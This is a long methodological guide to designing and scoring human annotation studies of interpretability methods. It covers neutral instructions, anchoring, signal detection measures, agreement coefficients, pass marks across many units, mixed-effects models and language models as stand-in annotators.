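The repetition affected models trained on the data. Parmar and colleagues trained models only on questions that followed the pattern and scored them on an accuracy measure from 0 to 100. Across seven data sets, the smaller models averaged 55.9 on new questions with the pattern and 42.2 on questions without it. The gap was widest on DROP, a test of reasoning with numbers, where the scores were 75.7 and 31.8. Those other DROP questions weren't simply harder, because a model trained on both kinds scored 78.9 on them. Training on the full data reduced the average gap to 4 points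 for smaller models and 1.4 for larger ones. (The models were T5 and others of its generation, far weaker than current ones.)

Naming an attribute leaves less room for invention than writing a question, so annotators may copy the examples less. Any copying would still be a problem, because a naming study measures agreement between annotators. If the only worked example is "hat gets bigger", people will look for accessories and write about size, and their answers will resemble one another for reasons unrelated to the unit. An automatic labeller trained on these names is likely to reproduce the pattern.

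Parmar and colleagues recommend varied examples and suggest showing each annotator a different random sample from a growing pool of earlier answers. In a naming study, earlier answers about the same unit would give the result away, so the pool should contain only answers to practice items.

### Six ways to lead, and how to avoid them

| Leading feature | Effect on annotators | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
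| Naming the attribute before showing the material | They look for it and may stop once they find it | Ask for a free answer first, then show the name |
| Giving the expected answer as the worked example | They copy its content or its form | Use unrelated material and several kinds of attribute |
| Revealing which explanation is the researchers' own | They can favour it | Use neutral labels and random order |
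| Showing only positive cases | "Yes" is always right, so they stop checking | Add inputs that leave the unit inactive, and descriptions of other units |
| Offering no "none of these" option | Those who see no pattern have to invent one | Offer the option and pay the same for it |
| Saying that the model is accurate | They give a doubtful explanation the benefit of the doubt | Leave accuracy out, or give the true rate for the items in the study |

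Background information can have the same effect as naming the attribute. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (Ahmadzadeh, Adhyapak et al., 2025) gives an example from solar astronomy. If annotators hear about an untested theory that some kinds of solar activity are more common in the Sun's northern hemisphere, they may label activity by its location instead of its shape, which would make the labels useless for testing the theory. Telling annotators that a unit comes from "a part of the model that processes eyewear" would similarly bias their labels.

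The guide also recommends an "uncertain" category, for the same reason that a naming task needs an "NA" option. Without one, annotators who are unsure have to guess, and their guesses are very hard to find afterwards because they look the same as confident answers.

Telling participants how accurate the model is is a mistake in studies that ask them whether a prediction is right. Participants in HIVE already believed more than half of the wrong predictions they saw with explanations, and hearing that the model is accurate would give them another reason to believe such predictions. The exception is a study of how people use a tool whose accuracy they would know in practice.

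Descriptions from other units help to expose vague labels, and they also reveal leading instructions that the researchers have overlooked. Suppose 80% of annotators say that a real description fits and 10% say that a mismatched one does, and that a leading instruction then leads half of those who would have said "no" to say "yes". Agreement with the real description rises to 90%, which looks like an improvement, but agreement with the mismatched one rises to 55%, so the gap between them halves from 70 points to 35. Random sets of images, like those in the CFM study, serve the same purpose when annotators have to supply the name.

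### Suggested answers can anchor experts

Experts can also be influenced by seeing a suggestion too early. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool for checking descriptions of the 16,384 latents in a sparse autoencoder. For each latent, the tool shows example texts alongside phrases that several language models agreed on. Three interpretability researchers each used it for about two hours to judge whether the descriptions were right and, if not, what had gone wrong.

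Two of the three experts consistently studied the texts and formed their own idea before reading the suggested phrases. The third read the phrases first. For one latent the suggestion was "missing", and this expert searched the texts for that idea, found few matches and marked the description as needing revision. Looking more closely at a later stage, the expert found paraphrases such as "citation omitted" and changed the verdict to well explained. The expert reversed the verdicts on two other latents in the same way. The paper attributes the three reversals to anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees, and recommends that such tools make people examine the evidence first.

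Three reversals by one person are weak evidence. The experts chose their own reading order, so the third expert may have differed from the others in other ways too. It is also surprising that the expert took "missing" too literally and rejected a good description, since one would expect a suggestion to make people agree too readily.

The tool's design may explain why only this kind of error appeared. Descriptions that an expert marked as needing revision got a second look at another stage, but accepted descriptions did not. If the suggested phrases had also led the expert to accept bad descriptions, nobody would have noticed.

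Showing the evidence before the suggested description is still sensible, and a study can easily enforce this order. Annotators type their own description, the page locks it, and the suggested one then appears for rating. This gives researchers a description in the annotator's own words and a rating of how well the suggested one fits. They can also see how often people abandoned their own idea.

### Rewriting an instruction

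The following invented instruction for the glasses edit contains most of the faults described above:

> Our new method reveals which features an accurate age classifier relies on. Watch how the glasses change in these four animations as the estimated age rises. What is the most prominent attribute that changes in all the images? Answer in one to four words, for example "bigger glasses".

A more neutral version could read:

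> You will see four pairs of pictures. Each pair shows two versions of one face, with version 1 on the left and version 2 on the right. Compare all four pairs before you answer. Does version 2 differ from version 1 in the same way in at least three of the pairs? Choose "yes", "no" or "yes, but I can't name the difference". If you chose "yes", describe the difference in one to four words. If you can't name it, click where you see it. Then list anything else that differs. Some sets have no shared difference. You will be paid the same whatever you answer.

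| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| "Our new method reveals" is gone | It shows whose method is under test and treats its success as a fact |
| "Accurate" is gone | It asks annotators to trust the model |
| "Age classifier" and "estimated age" are gone | They make people look for wrinkles and grey hair |
| "The glasses" becomes "two versions of one face" | The old wording contains the answer |
| Numbered versions side by side replace the animations | A looping animation has no clear direction, so people can't say whether glasses appear or disappear |
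| "Compare all four pairs" is new | It discourages people from answering after the first face |
| "What changes in all the images?" becomes "Does version 2 differ in the same way?" | The old question assumes that there is a shared change, which is what the study should test |
| "All" becomes "at least three" | One failed edit shouldn't force a "no" |
| "Attribute" becomes "difference" | Annotators may not know the technical term |
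| "No" and "can't name" are separate options | They distinguish people who see nothing from people who lack a word |
| Annotators click on a difference they can't name | The location helps to show whether they saw the same thing |
| "Most prominent" is gone, and people list other differences | Side effects, such as darker skin around the eyes, now get into the data |
| The example is gone | People would copy it |
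| The last two sentences are new | They make "no" an acceptable answer |

The limit of one to four words stays because it keeps the answers comparable without suggesting what they should be. For each annotator, a program should choose at random which version goes on the left and keep that choice for all four pairs. The sentence telling annotators that some sets have no shared difference has to be true, so the study needs to include such sets. That sentence may make cautious people answer "no" too often, which the study can check by including sets with an obvious difference.

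Practice items can use pictures of chairs to explain the format. In one set the legs get longer, in another the seat turns from blue to red, and in a third nothing changes consistently. These sets cover shape, colour and the answer "no" without mentioning faces. Ahmadzadeh and colleagues also suggest showing annotators bad answers alongside good ones. A bad answer here would be "looks different", which is too vague.

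### Hiding which explanation is which

When a study compares explanations, annotators shouldn't know which one the researchers built. Labels such as "Explanation A", "B" and "C" hide the methods' names, but they are neutral only if assigned at random. If the new method is always A and always comes first, it gains from any preference for the first option and from the association of A with a top grade. Three explanations can be shown in six orders, so 60 annotators can be split into groups of ten, one for each order.

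Even when the labels hide the method names, style can show annotators which descriptions come from the same method. If one method produces "glasses" and another "eyewear, including sunglasses and reading glasses, worn by adults", annotators will soon notice the pattern. Giving all descriptions the same font, punctuation and maximum length removes some of these clues. But shortening a description may change its meaning, so it is better to accept some difference in style than to test a description that the method didn't produce.

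The people who run the study should also be blinded. Mummolo and Peterson note that demand effects in laboratory experiments come mainly from subtle cues that researchers give in person, and that online studies remove these cues. Supervised sessions help to keep chatbots out, but they make such cues possible again. A supervisor who nods at "glasses" and waits after "eyebrows" can lead annotators to an answer even when the instructions are carefully worded. The supervisor should therefore read from a script and not know the expected answers.

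Asking annotators afterwards whether they guessed the purpose is a weak check. Orne described a "pact of ignorance", in which participants hide what they know to avoid spoiling the study, and researchers don't press them because they would lose the data. *The good-subject effect* (2008) also reports that such questions may fail to detect what participants knew. A multiple-choice question is better because its results can be compared with the rate expected from guessing. When Mummolo and Peterson asked people to pick the hypothesis from six or seven options, 33% of those who had not been told it were right, about twice the rate expected from guessing. For a comparison of three explanations, the question could be "Which of these do you think the researchers made?"

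### Testing the wording before the study

Researchers can quickly test for leading wording by giving people the instructions without the pictures and asking them to answer anyway. Most people given the leading instruction above would write "glasses", while those given the neutral one would have to guess. Their guesses show how often people would name the expected attribute by luck. Twenty people are enough to catch a serious problem.

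Simulated respondents can help find questions that people will misread. *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that has a language model answer a draft questionnaire as 50 invented people with different backgrounds. The tool examines the reasoning the model writes before each answer, rather than how realistic the answers are. A second step looks for questions that the invented people understood differently, and the researcher decides what to change.

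In one example, a draft question asked how often people had encountered online content made with AI. A simulated person who knew little about AI answered "Rarely", reasoning that they would be bad at spotting it, while one who knew a lot answered "Often". The question was measuring confidence in spotting AI content as well as exposure to it, so the tool suggested asking about content that people believed came from AI.

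Hazra and colleagues report that the tool produced more new and higher-quality criticisms than pilots with people did, at a similar or lower cost. It also did better than a model that criticised the design without simulating anyone. Twelve researchers who tried it on their own studies found it useful. The argument that a question with several incompatible readings is defective, whoever comes up with them, is partly convincing, but a language model can find an odd reading of almost any sentence, and the simulation can't show how many real people would share it. The tool is best for listing possible misreadings before a small pilot in which five or ten people can explain the question in their own words and think aloud as they answer.

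The method of de Quidt and colleagues can measure any pressure that remains after the pilot. One group reads that the researchers expect most sets to have a shared difference, and another reads that they expect most sets to have none. If 80% of the first group and 72% of the second name a difference, the figure without pressure probably lies between the two. This assumes that people follow the stated expectation rather than resist it. They did so on average in the economic tasks, but the meta-analysis suggests that this may not be true everywhere.

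### Instructions that are too vague

Researchers who worry about leading annotators may cut the instructions to almost nothing. Suppose annotators see the edited faces with only the question "What do you see?" One person writes "a woman", another "smiling", a third "fake photos" and a fourth "glasses". All four may have noticed the glasses, but only one thought the question was about them. The researchers would report 25% agreement and wrongly conclude that the attribute is hard to recognise.

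Vague instructions don't prevent demand effects. Orne argued that participants always form some idea of an experiment's purpose, however few cues they have. When the purpose is unclear, their ideas differ, which adds noise instead of a consistent bias.

This problem is harder to detect with rating questions than with naming questions. If a study asks annotators whether a unit is "interpretable", one may take this to mean "I can see a pattern", another "I could explain the pattern to someone else", and a third "this would help me understand the model". If all three answer "yes", the data would not show that they answered different questions.

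To avoid leading annotators, instructions should be specific about the task without hinting at the answer. Annotators need to know what to compare, what counts as a pattern, what form the answer should take and what to do if they see no pattern. For the rating question, the instruction could be "Answer 'yes' if you could describe what these images share well enough for another person to pick out one more." This gives everyone the same standard without suggesting what the images share.

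## Deciding what counts as detecting an attribute

Clear instructions give annotators a common standard for their answers, but researchers also need a standard for the results. "People recognised the glasses" could mean that two people out of six wrote "glasses" or that all six did. A detection criterion settles this before data collection with four decisions:

| Decision | Possible rule for the glasses edit |
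|---|---|
| What annotators see | Four pairs of faces, drawn at random from the edited photographs |
| Which responses count | Descriptions that two blind coders both place under "eyewear" |
| How many annotators must give one | At least 7 of 10 |
| What the result must beat | The share who name eyewear when the pairs have no shared difference |

In the StylEx replication, 90% of participants named the glasses and 30% wrote "skin" for the skin edit. At those rates, the glasses would pass the 7-of-10 rule with 99% of new groups of ten annotators, and "skin" would pass with 1%. An attribute that half of people name would pass with 17%.

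A rule that all annotators must agree becomes stricter as more annotators are added. If 90% of people would name the glasses, six annotators will all name them 53% of the time, but thirty will do so only 4% of the time. Requiring a set share of annotators to agree is therefore better than requiring all of them to.

The required number also depends on the claim. Suppose a pilot without pictures finds that 10% of people write "glasses" anyway. Four or more people out of ten would then write it by chance only 1.3% of the time, so four is enough to show that the pictures made a difference, but not that most people recognise the attribute.

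### Separating sensitivity from a habit of saying yes

Some annotators say "present" at the faintest hint of a frame, and others only when they are sure. Signal detection theory separates this habit from the ability to see the attribute. It assumes that each item gives an annotator some amount of evidence, and that the annotator says "present" when the evidence exceeds a personal threshold. (The theory calls this threshold the "criterion", which is easy to confuse with the researchers' detection criterion.)

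The calculation needs two rates. The hit rate H is the share of items with the attribute that annotators mark "present", and the false-alarm rate F is the share of items without it that they mark "present". Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give these formulas for sensitivity, d′, and response bias, c:

d′ = z(H) − z(F),  c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into the matching point on a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. A d′ of 0 means annotators can't tell the two kinds of item apart. A negative c means they lean towards "present", and a positive c means they lean towards "absent".

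Suppose two groups judge the same items, half of which have the attribute:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate | 60% | 30% |
| All answers correct | 65% | 70% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| Response bias, c | −0.77 | 0 |

Group A's hit rate is 20 points higher than group B's, but its percentage of correct answers is 5 points lower. The groups can see the attribute about equally well, but group A says "present" more readily. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate doesn't remove this bias either, since it gives 30 points for group A and 40 for group B.

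Studies need to include items without the attribute because the hit rate alone is almost no guide to sensitivity. With a hit rate of 90%, d′ is 0 if the false-alarm rate is also 90%, 1.03 if it is 60% and 2.56 if it is 10%. A study that shows only faces whose glasses change can't distinguish these cases.

Forced choice avoids most of the problem, because annotators compare the options and need no threshold. If annotators don't favour either position on the screen, the theory predicts that they will score Φ(d′/√2) on a two-option task, where Φ turns a point on the normal curve back into a proportion. Both groups above should score about 77%. Researchers can use this formula to compare a yes-or-no study with a forced-choice one.

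In the HIVE results, if believing one of the model's correct predictions counts as a hit and believing a wrong one counts as a false alarm, GradCAM's heat maps give a d′ of 0.15 and a c of −0.52, while ProtoPNet gives a d′ of 0.53 and a c of −0.36. Participants leaned towards belief with both methods but were better at telling correct predictions from wrong ones with ProtoPNet. These values are approximate because they pool people who may have had different thresholds.

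Response bias can shift without any change in what people see. Stanislaw and Todorov cite work in which changing the definition of reasonable doubt changed jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell guilty defendants from innocent ones. According to *Mistaking imagination for reality*, imagining a stimulus makes people more willing to report it, so an instruction that mentions glasses may well lower their threshold for answering "glasses".

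The formulas assume that the evidence follows a normal curve with the same spread for both kinds of item. A yes-or-no task can't test this assumption, but confidence ratings can, because each point on the scale acts as a separate threshold.

d′ also cannot be calculated when a rate is 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. Stanislaw and Todorov say that the usual correction changes only these extreme rates, but that another may work better. The second correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of items of each kind. An annotator with 10 hits out of 10 and 2 false alarms out of 10 then has a d′ of 2.44. Researchers should apply this correction to every annotator, not just those with a rate of 0 or 1.

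### Choosing what to compare with

The choice of items "without the attribute" can change whether annotators appear to detect it. If we count finding a pattern in a BERT neuron's sentences as a hit, Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators had a d′ of 1.92 when compared against random samples of sentences, but −0.07 when compared against sentences from random directions.

The score from guessing also needs checking, because an unintended clue can raise it. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* describes such a clue in an intruder task with five stretches of protein, where guessing should give 20%. Each genuine example was centred on the place where the latent was most active. When the intruder had the right number of highlights but in random positions, a program given only the highlight positions found it 80% of the time by choosing the example with no highlight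 at its centre. Copying a real pattern of highlights onto the intruder reduced the program's score to 20.4%. Text-based intruder tasks that centre their passages in the same way could have this fault too.

A study also needs control items that should pass. The judge in the Boltz-1 study was a language model, and at first it scored 17% on latents known to respond to a particular amino acid, because the length of its answers was limited. With a higher limit, it scored 97%. Without these controls, the low score would have looked like evidence that the latents were meaningless. In a human study, pictures that load too small could cause the same problem.

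### Pass marks for many units

When a study tests hundreds of units, many meaningless ones will pass a threshold that seems strict for a single unit. Someone who guesses on ten two-option trials has a 5.5% chance of getting at least eight right. If eight is the pass mark, about five or six out of 100 meaningless units would pass, and the chance that at least one passes is over 99%.

Chance passes matter more when few units are meaningful. Suppose people get 80% of trials right on a meaningful unit, so it passes the 8-of-10 mark 68% of the time. If 50 of 100 units are meaningful, about 34 of them pass, along with about three meaningless ones. If only five are meaningful, three or four of them pass, along with about five meaningless ones, so most of the units counted as "interpretable" passed by chance.

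The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the accepted error rate by the number of tests. For 100 units and an overall rate of 5%, each unit must reach p < 0.0005. Ten two-option trials can't do this, since guessing gives a perfect score about once in 1,000 attempts. This table shows what other pass marks achieve:

| Two-option trials | Pass mark | Meaningless units that pass | Units with 80% true accuracy that pass |
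|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 5.5% | 68% |
| 20 | 15 | 2.1% | 80% |
| 20 | 18 | 0.02% | 21% |
| 40 | 31 | 0.03% | 73% |

With 20 trials, the corrected pass mark rejects nearly four fifths of the good units. With 40 trials, most of them pass. Offering more answer options per trial also helps, because a score of 8 out of 10 on a five-option intruder task already meets the corrected standard. A less strict alternative is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of meaningless units among those that pass. This suits a study that will check the passing units again.

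These calculations assume that the answers are independent, but answers from ten people to the same trial are not. If the wrong option happens to resemble the reference images, most people will choose it. Each unit therefore needs several different trials.

Two reasonable rules gave very different counts in the Boltz-1 study. Of the 141 latents tested, 61 scored significantly above 20% (p < 0.05, uncorrected for multiple tests), but only 17 reached the paper's own threshold of 50% correct. A latent with the median number of trials, 42, needed 14 correct answers to pass the significance test and 21 to reach the threshold.

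Luck explains only a small part of the difference. If all 141 latents had been meaningless, about seven would have passed the significance test, and fewer than one would have reached 50%. Most of the 61 therefore had something the judge could detect, but often not much. By the formula for guessing, a score of 14 out of 42 corresponds to knowing the answer on 17% of trials. The significance test is the right way to show that a latent isn't random, but calling a latent interpretable requires a threshold like 50%.

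Meeting even the stricter bar didn't show what the judge had recognised. A simple rule based only on which amino acids were highlighted also met it for 16 of the same 17 latents. When the intruder's highlights had the same most common amino acid as the genuine examples, the judge did no better than guessing.

A pass mark is less informative when a method can revise its output until it passes. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an AI agent that describes what activates a latent, what the latent does to the model's output and how the two are connected. A language model rated the connection from 1 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark, and 80% of 250 latents passed this and two other tests. Lowering the mark to 3 left the pass rate unchanged, but raising it to 5 cut the rate to 16.4%. The agent stopped revising once a description passed every test, which probably explains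 why so many ratings were exactly 4.

### Agreement on rare attributes

Researchers often report how well annotators agree as evidence that an attribute is recognisable. For a rare attribute, raw agreement is nearly always high. Suppose two annotators each look for goggles in 100 images and mark five, but only one image is the same:

| | B says "present" | B says "absent" |
|---|---|---|
| A says "present" | 1 | 4 |
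| A says "absent" | 4 | 91 |

They agree on 92 images, 91 of which neither of them marked. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, P_o, with the agreement that two people would reach if they marked images at random but equally often, P_e:

κ = (P_o − P_e)/(1 − P_e)

Here P_e is 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.905)/0.095, or about 0.16. (Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0.) Two real cases show how little raw agreement can reveal:

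| Judgements | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers passing or failing 40 descriptions of latents, from Liu and colleagues | 92.5% | 0.83 |
| The invented search for goggles | 92% | 0.16 |
| Two raters checking medical questions and answers, from *BanTMedQA* (2026) | 90.4% | −0.01 |

In *BanTMedQA*, each of the two raters answered "agree" 95% of the time. Two people choosing "agree" at random that often would match on 90.5% of items, slightly more than the raters did.

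Some researchers prefer AC1, which Gwet (2008) introduced in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* as a more stable alternative to kappa. It estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.91 for the goggles and 0.89 for *BanTMedQA*. But *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that AC1 can be positive even when annotators answer independently. Two people who each mark 5% of images at random would get an average AC1 of about 0.90, so a high AC1 is no evidence that anyone recognises a rare attribute.

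Kappa depends on how common the attribute is. Suppose two annotators each have a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and make their mistakes independently. Their kappa is 0.49 if half the images show the attribute and 0.20 if 5% do, although their hit and false-alarm rates are the same. Comparing kappas for a common attribute and a rare one is therefore misleading. Kappa is also unstable when there are few positive cases. For goggles, it would have risen from 0.16 to 0.37 if the two annotators had both identified them in two pictures instead of one.

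*Multi-Label Agreement* recommends looking at positive and negative agreement separately. If both annotators mark *a* images and only one marks another *b*, positive agreement is 2*a*/(2*a* + *b*). For the goggles it is 2/10, or 20%, compared with about 5% for random marking. Negative agreement is 96%. These two figures describe the result better than any single coefficient because they show that the annotators agree on which images have no goggles but mostly disagree on which do.

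### Noise or a vague attribute

Low agreement may mean that annotators made mistakes, or that the attribute has no clear boundary. The easiest way to tell which is to show annotators some items twice, far enough apart that they don't remember their first answer. Suppose ten people judge whether a man in ski goggles is wearing glasses, and five say yes. If many of them change their answer the second time, the disagreement is mostly noise. If the same five say yes again, they have a different idea from the other five of what counts as glasses.

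| Pattern | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| People change their own answers | Unclear images or inattention | Improve the images or collect more judgements |
| People repeat their answers but split on the same few items | A vague attribute | Report the split or define the attribute more narrowly |
| People order the items alike, but some say yes more often | Different thresholds | Compare d′ or discuss borderline examples |
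| One person differs from everyone else | Carelessness, a misunderstanding or special knowledge | Read that person's reasons before deciding |

When raters use different thresholds, they can seem to disagree more deeply than they do. Stanislaw and Todorov recall that in 1949 the president of a radiological society was disturbed that radiologists classified the same X-rays differently. Response bias turned out to be part of the explanation. In *Exposía* (2026), a study of academic writing, one group of graders scored a criterion 0.31 points lower on average than another, and most of their disagreements were by a single grade. The study distinguishes this difference in thresholds from two other causes of low agreement, rare categories and ambiguous grading rules.

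More annotators reduce noise, but they can't make a vague attribute precise. If half of all people count goggles as glasses, 1,000 annotators will only measure that split more accurately. Pooling ratings with Bayes' rule, as *Beyond Top Activations* does, would be a mistake for goggles because it treats every disagreement as an error about a single right answer. A vague attribute can still be recognisable. People disagree about where an angry tone begins, but they recognise shouting, so "angry tone" may still be a good description of a unit that responds more strongly to angrier texts.

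### More annotators or more items

A study samples units and images as well as people. Suppose every annotator judges one item from each of a set of units. The standard error of the average score is roughly

SE = √(σ_a²/a + σ_u²/u + σ_e²/(au))

Here a is the number of annotators, u is the number of units, and σ_a and σ_u measure how much scores vary between annotators and between units. The remaining variation in single answers is σ_e. Suppose these are 10, 15 and 40 percentage points:

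| Annotators | Units | Judgements | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 5.6 points |
| 300 | 10 | 3,000 | 4.8 points |
| 30 | 40 | 1,200 | 3.2 points |

Using ten times as many annotators barely reduces the error, because the study still has only ten units. Even an unlimited number of annotators would leave an error of 4.7 points. If the ten units happen to be unusually clear, adding annotators won't show whether other units are as clear.

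Many analyses ignore this. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) complains that researchers seldom take the sampling of stimuli into account, despite many warnings. The usual solution is a mixed-effects model, which treats both people and items as samples from larger populations. For a comparison of two explanation methods, with different units for each, it could be

logit P(correct) = β₀ + β₁x + p_i + q_j

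The logit is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, x is 0 for one method and 1 for the other, p_i is how much better or worse than average annotator i is, and q_j is how easy unit j is. The study tests whether β₁ differs from zero after p and q account for differences between annotators and between units. If the same people judge both methods, the model should also allow the difference between methods to vary from person to person.

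Treating every answer as independent makes weak results look strong. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, used real human ratings to simulate comparisons between two models, one of them deliberately made worse. In a chatbot safety data set, a comparison using 5,000 ratings gave p = 0.045 when the simulation tracked who gave each rating, and p = 0.019 when it didn't. In a data set of toxic comments, tracking raters raised the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

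Pandita and colleagues recommend more annotators per item, and they cite two other studies from 2026 in which this often helped more than adding items. The best balance depends on the task. In their own work, one rating per item was enough to compare accuracy on the toxic comments, while the safety data needed 40. People disagree a great deal about whether a conversation is safe, so each conversation needs many judgements. People will disagree less about glasses, and units will probably vary more, which favours adding units. A pilot can estimate how much both people and units vary.

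Researchers can also use the pilot to calculate power, the chance that the study will detect a difference of a given size. They can simulate the planned study a thousand times with that difference built in and count how often the analysis detects it. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018) recommends at least 1,600 observations per condition, such as 40 people judging 40 items. That figure is for reaction times, so it is only a starting point for annotation studies.

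The same reasoning applies to replications. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that they need new items as well as new people. Showing the same four faces to another 30 people can't reveal that the glasses edit works only on those faces.

### Fixing the rule in advance

The preregistered plan for a detection study should include the four decisions in the criterion, the method for sampling units and images, the number of annotators, the exclusion rules, the statistical model and the correction for multiple tests. It should also set out how the researchers will handle awkward cases, such as two coders disagreeing or an annotator skipping half the items.

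Researchers who don't set the rule in advance may be tempted to adjust it after seeing the answers. If six of ten annotators name the glasses, the researchers might decide that a majority is enough. If only five do, they might start accepting "eyes" as a match for "eyewear".

The Boltz-1 paper is unusually open about which decisions came before the results. The researchers fixed the 50% bar, a round number, in advance, and also report their main comparison with bars of 40% and 60%. They chose which latents to test after an earlier comparison found no effect, and thought of their best predictor of a latent's score only after seeing the results. They call the comparisons with that predictor exploratory and say it needs testing on new latents.

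Researchers can use pilot data to choose a pass mark, but the pilot's units and answers shouldn't count towards the final result. They can explore the data afterwards if they label those analyses as exploratory. For example, if they find that people recognise glasses only on older faces, they can preregister that as the hypothesis for a new study with different faces.

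## Replacing human judges with models and labelled data

In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders with 65,536 latents each. Testing every latent in one of them with 40 forced-choice trials would take 2.6 million human judgements, so researchers who want scores on that scale need a substitute for annotators. Some have a model do the annotator's task. Others compare units with a data set that people labelled earlier, or use experts' published descriptions as an answer key.

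### Models that play the annotator

The two-image task was an early candidate for automation because Zimmermann and colleagues had published their participants' responses, confidence and reaction times so that others could build and check automatic measures. They tested two simple predictors themselves, the sharpness of a unit's activity within an image and the rarity of its activity, but neither was meaningfully related to how well people did.

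In 2023, *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* replaced the participants with LPIPS, a program that uses the inner layers of an image classifier to estimate how alike two pictures look. In each trial, LPIPS compared both options with the unit's nine top images and picked the option with the closest single match. Its picks agreed fairly well with people's for two early layers of ResNet50, with an AUC of up to 0.71 (0.5 is chance), and less well for later layers. This is probably because early layers respond to colours and textures, while later ones respond to things such as dogs, which can look very different from one another. The rest of the study used only an early layer.

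Language models can follow written instructions, so they can stand in for people on many more tasks. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) had language models predict a classifier's outputs from lists of concepts, and ran 24,560 experimental settings for about $7. The paper presents this as an approximation that can help decide which human studies are worth running. The approximation needs care because language models can guess many of a classifier's outputs without any explanation.

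### Five human studies repeated with 14 models

In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) make the broadest comparison of language models with real participants. They adapted five published studies and had 14 models answer in place of the participants. They measured how closely the models' rankings of the explanations matched people's, using a rank correlation that is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse.

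| Task | Human result | Average correlation | Models above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say how likely you are to see a recommended film | Ranking of six explanations | 0.76 | 14 |
| Learn a rule from examples | Counterfactuals, then causes, then no explanation | 0.71 | 13 |
| Predict incomes with an AI's help | Similar cases, then no AI, then feature scores | 0.67 | 14 |
| Improve a classifier by editing its training data | Data and model information, then data only, then model only | 0.57 | 12 |
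| Rate plans for getting a loan approved | Less willing when the plan demands more | 0.51 | 14 |

The overall average was 0.65. Part of that is easier to achieve than it sounds. Three of the studies rank only three conditions, so a random order has a positive correlation half the time, and one swapped pair of neighbours still gives 0.5. Nine of the 14 models scored exactly 0.5 on the income task. The result for learning a rule is more impressive, because eight models reproduced the human order exactly, when two or three would do so by luck. (The models probably share a good deal of training data, so they are not 14 independent confirmations.)

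The loan figure is instead the correlation, within each model's own ratings, between the size of a plan and the reluctance to carry it out. People showed only a moderate correlation, so a model that scores 0.76 may be following the rule more strictly than people do. Leaving out this study changes the average only slightly, to 0.68.

More capable models weren't reliably better substitutes for human judges. GPT-5 mini had the highest average, 0.88, and the newer and larger GPT-5.5 had 0.71, though the uncertainty intervals overlap.

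### When a model keeps the human ranking

A model's ratings can all be wrong and still put explanations in the right order. Kenny and colleagues write the model's average rating of explanation i as the human average plus an error:

μ_M(i) = μ_H(i) + ε(i)

The model is certain to keep the human order of two explanations if

|ε(i) − ε(j)| < |μ_H(i) − μ_H(j)|

Suppose people rate explanation A at 4.0 and B at 3.0. If a model overrates A by 1.0 and B by 1.5, its ratings are 5.0 and 4.5, so A still ranks higher. If it overrates A by only 0.2 and B by 1.5, its ratings are 4.2 and 4.5, and the order reverses. The order is always preserved when the two errors differ by less than the gap between the human ratings. It can also be preserved when they differ by more, because overrating A more than B widens the gap.

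Across 26 pairs of conditions, more models matched the human order when the difference between the human results was larger (a correlation of 0.54). Models are therefore most dependable for comparing very different conditions, such as when one shows counterfactuals and the other shows no explanation. They are much less dependable for comparing a new method with a close rival, which is what researchers more often want to do. Researchers also don't know how large the human difference is before they run the human study, so they can't tell in advance how far to trust a model's ranking.

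Among the tasks that compare rankings, the models did worst on the one that involved editing training data. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored −0.5, although both had matched the human order perfectly on the income task. The explanations overlapped, since one condition combined the other two, and the differences between conditions in the human results were small. Accuracy was also a coarse measure, because each edited classifier was tested on only 116 cases and a single case changed its accuracy by 0.86 percentage points. In a sample of the models' attempts, 19 of the 40 that set a new best did so by exactly one case.

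A second version of the income study failed for a different reason. The task was to identify people's professions from short biographies, and the models did this so well unaided that explanations could help little. Kenny and colleagues left this version out of their main results. Studies of attributes face the same problem because a language model can recognise things that many lay annotators can't. For example, a model that recognises a nuthatch will approve a label that most people can't check.

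Collecting more answers from the model doesn't help with these problems. With 100 responses per condition, 93.4% of comparisons gave the same result as the full data from the same model, so the estimates are precise, but they may still differ from people's answers. Repeated answers from one model also needn't vary as people's do, so they can't be relied on to show, for example, that half the population counts ski goggles as glasses. Kenny and colleagues recommend using models to narrow down the candidates and people to test those that remain, which seems about right.

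### How 97.3% agreement can go with a correlation of 0.74

Jin and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to judge latents and checked it against three annotators on 30 latents. For each latent, an annotator read texts that activated it, wrote a one-sentence description, and predicted which of 15 new texts would activate it. On average, 97.3% of an annotator's predictions matched the model's. A latent's score is the share of predictions about it that were correct. The annotators' scores and the model's correlated at only 0.74 on average, ranging from 0.63 to 0.86.

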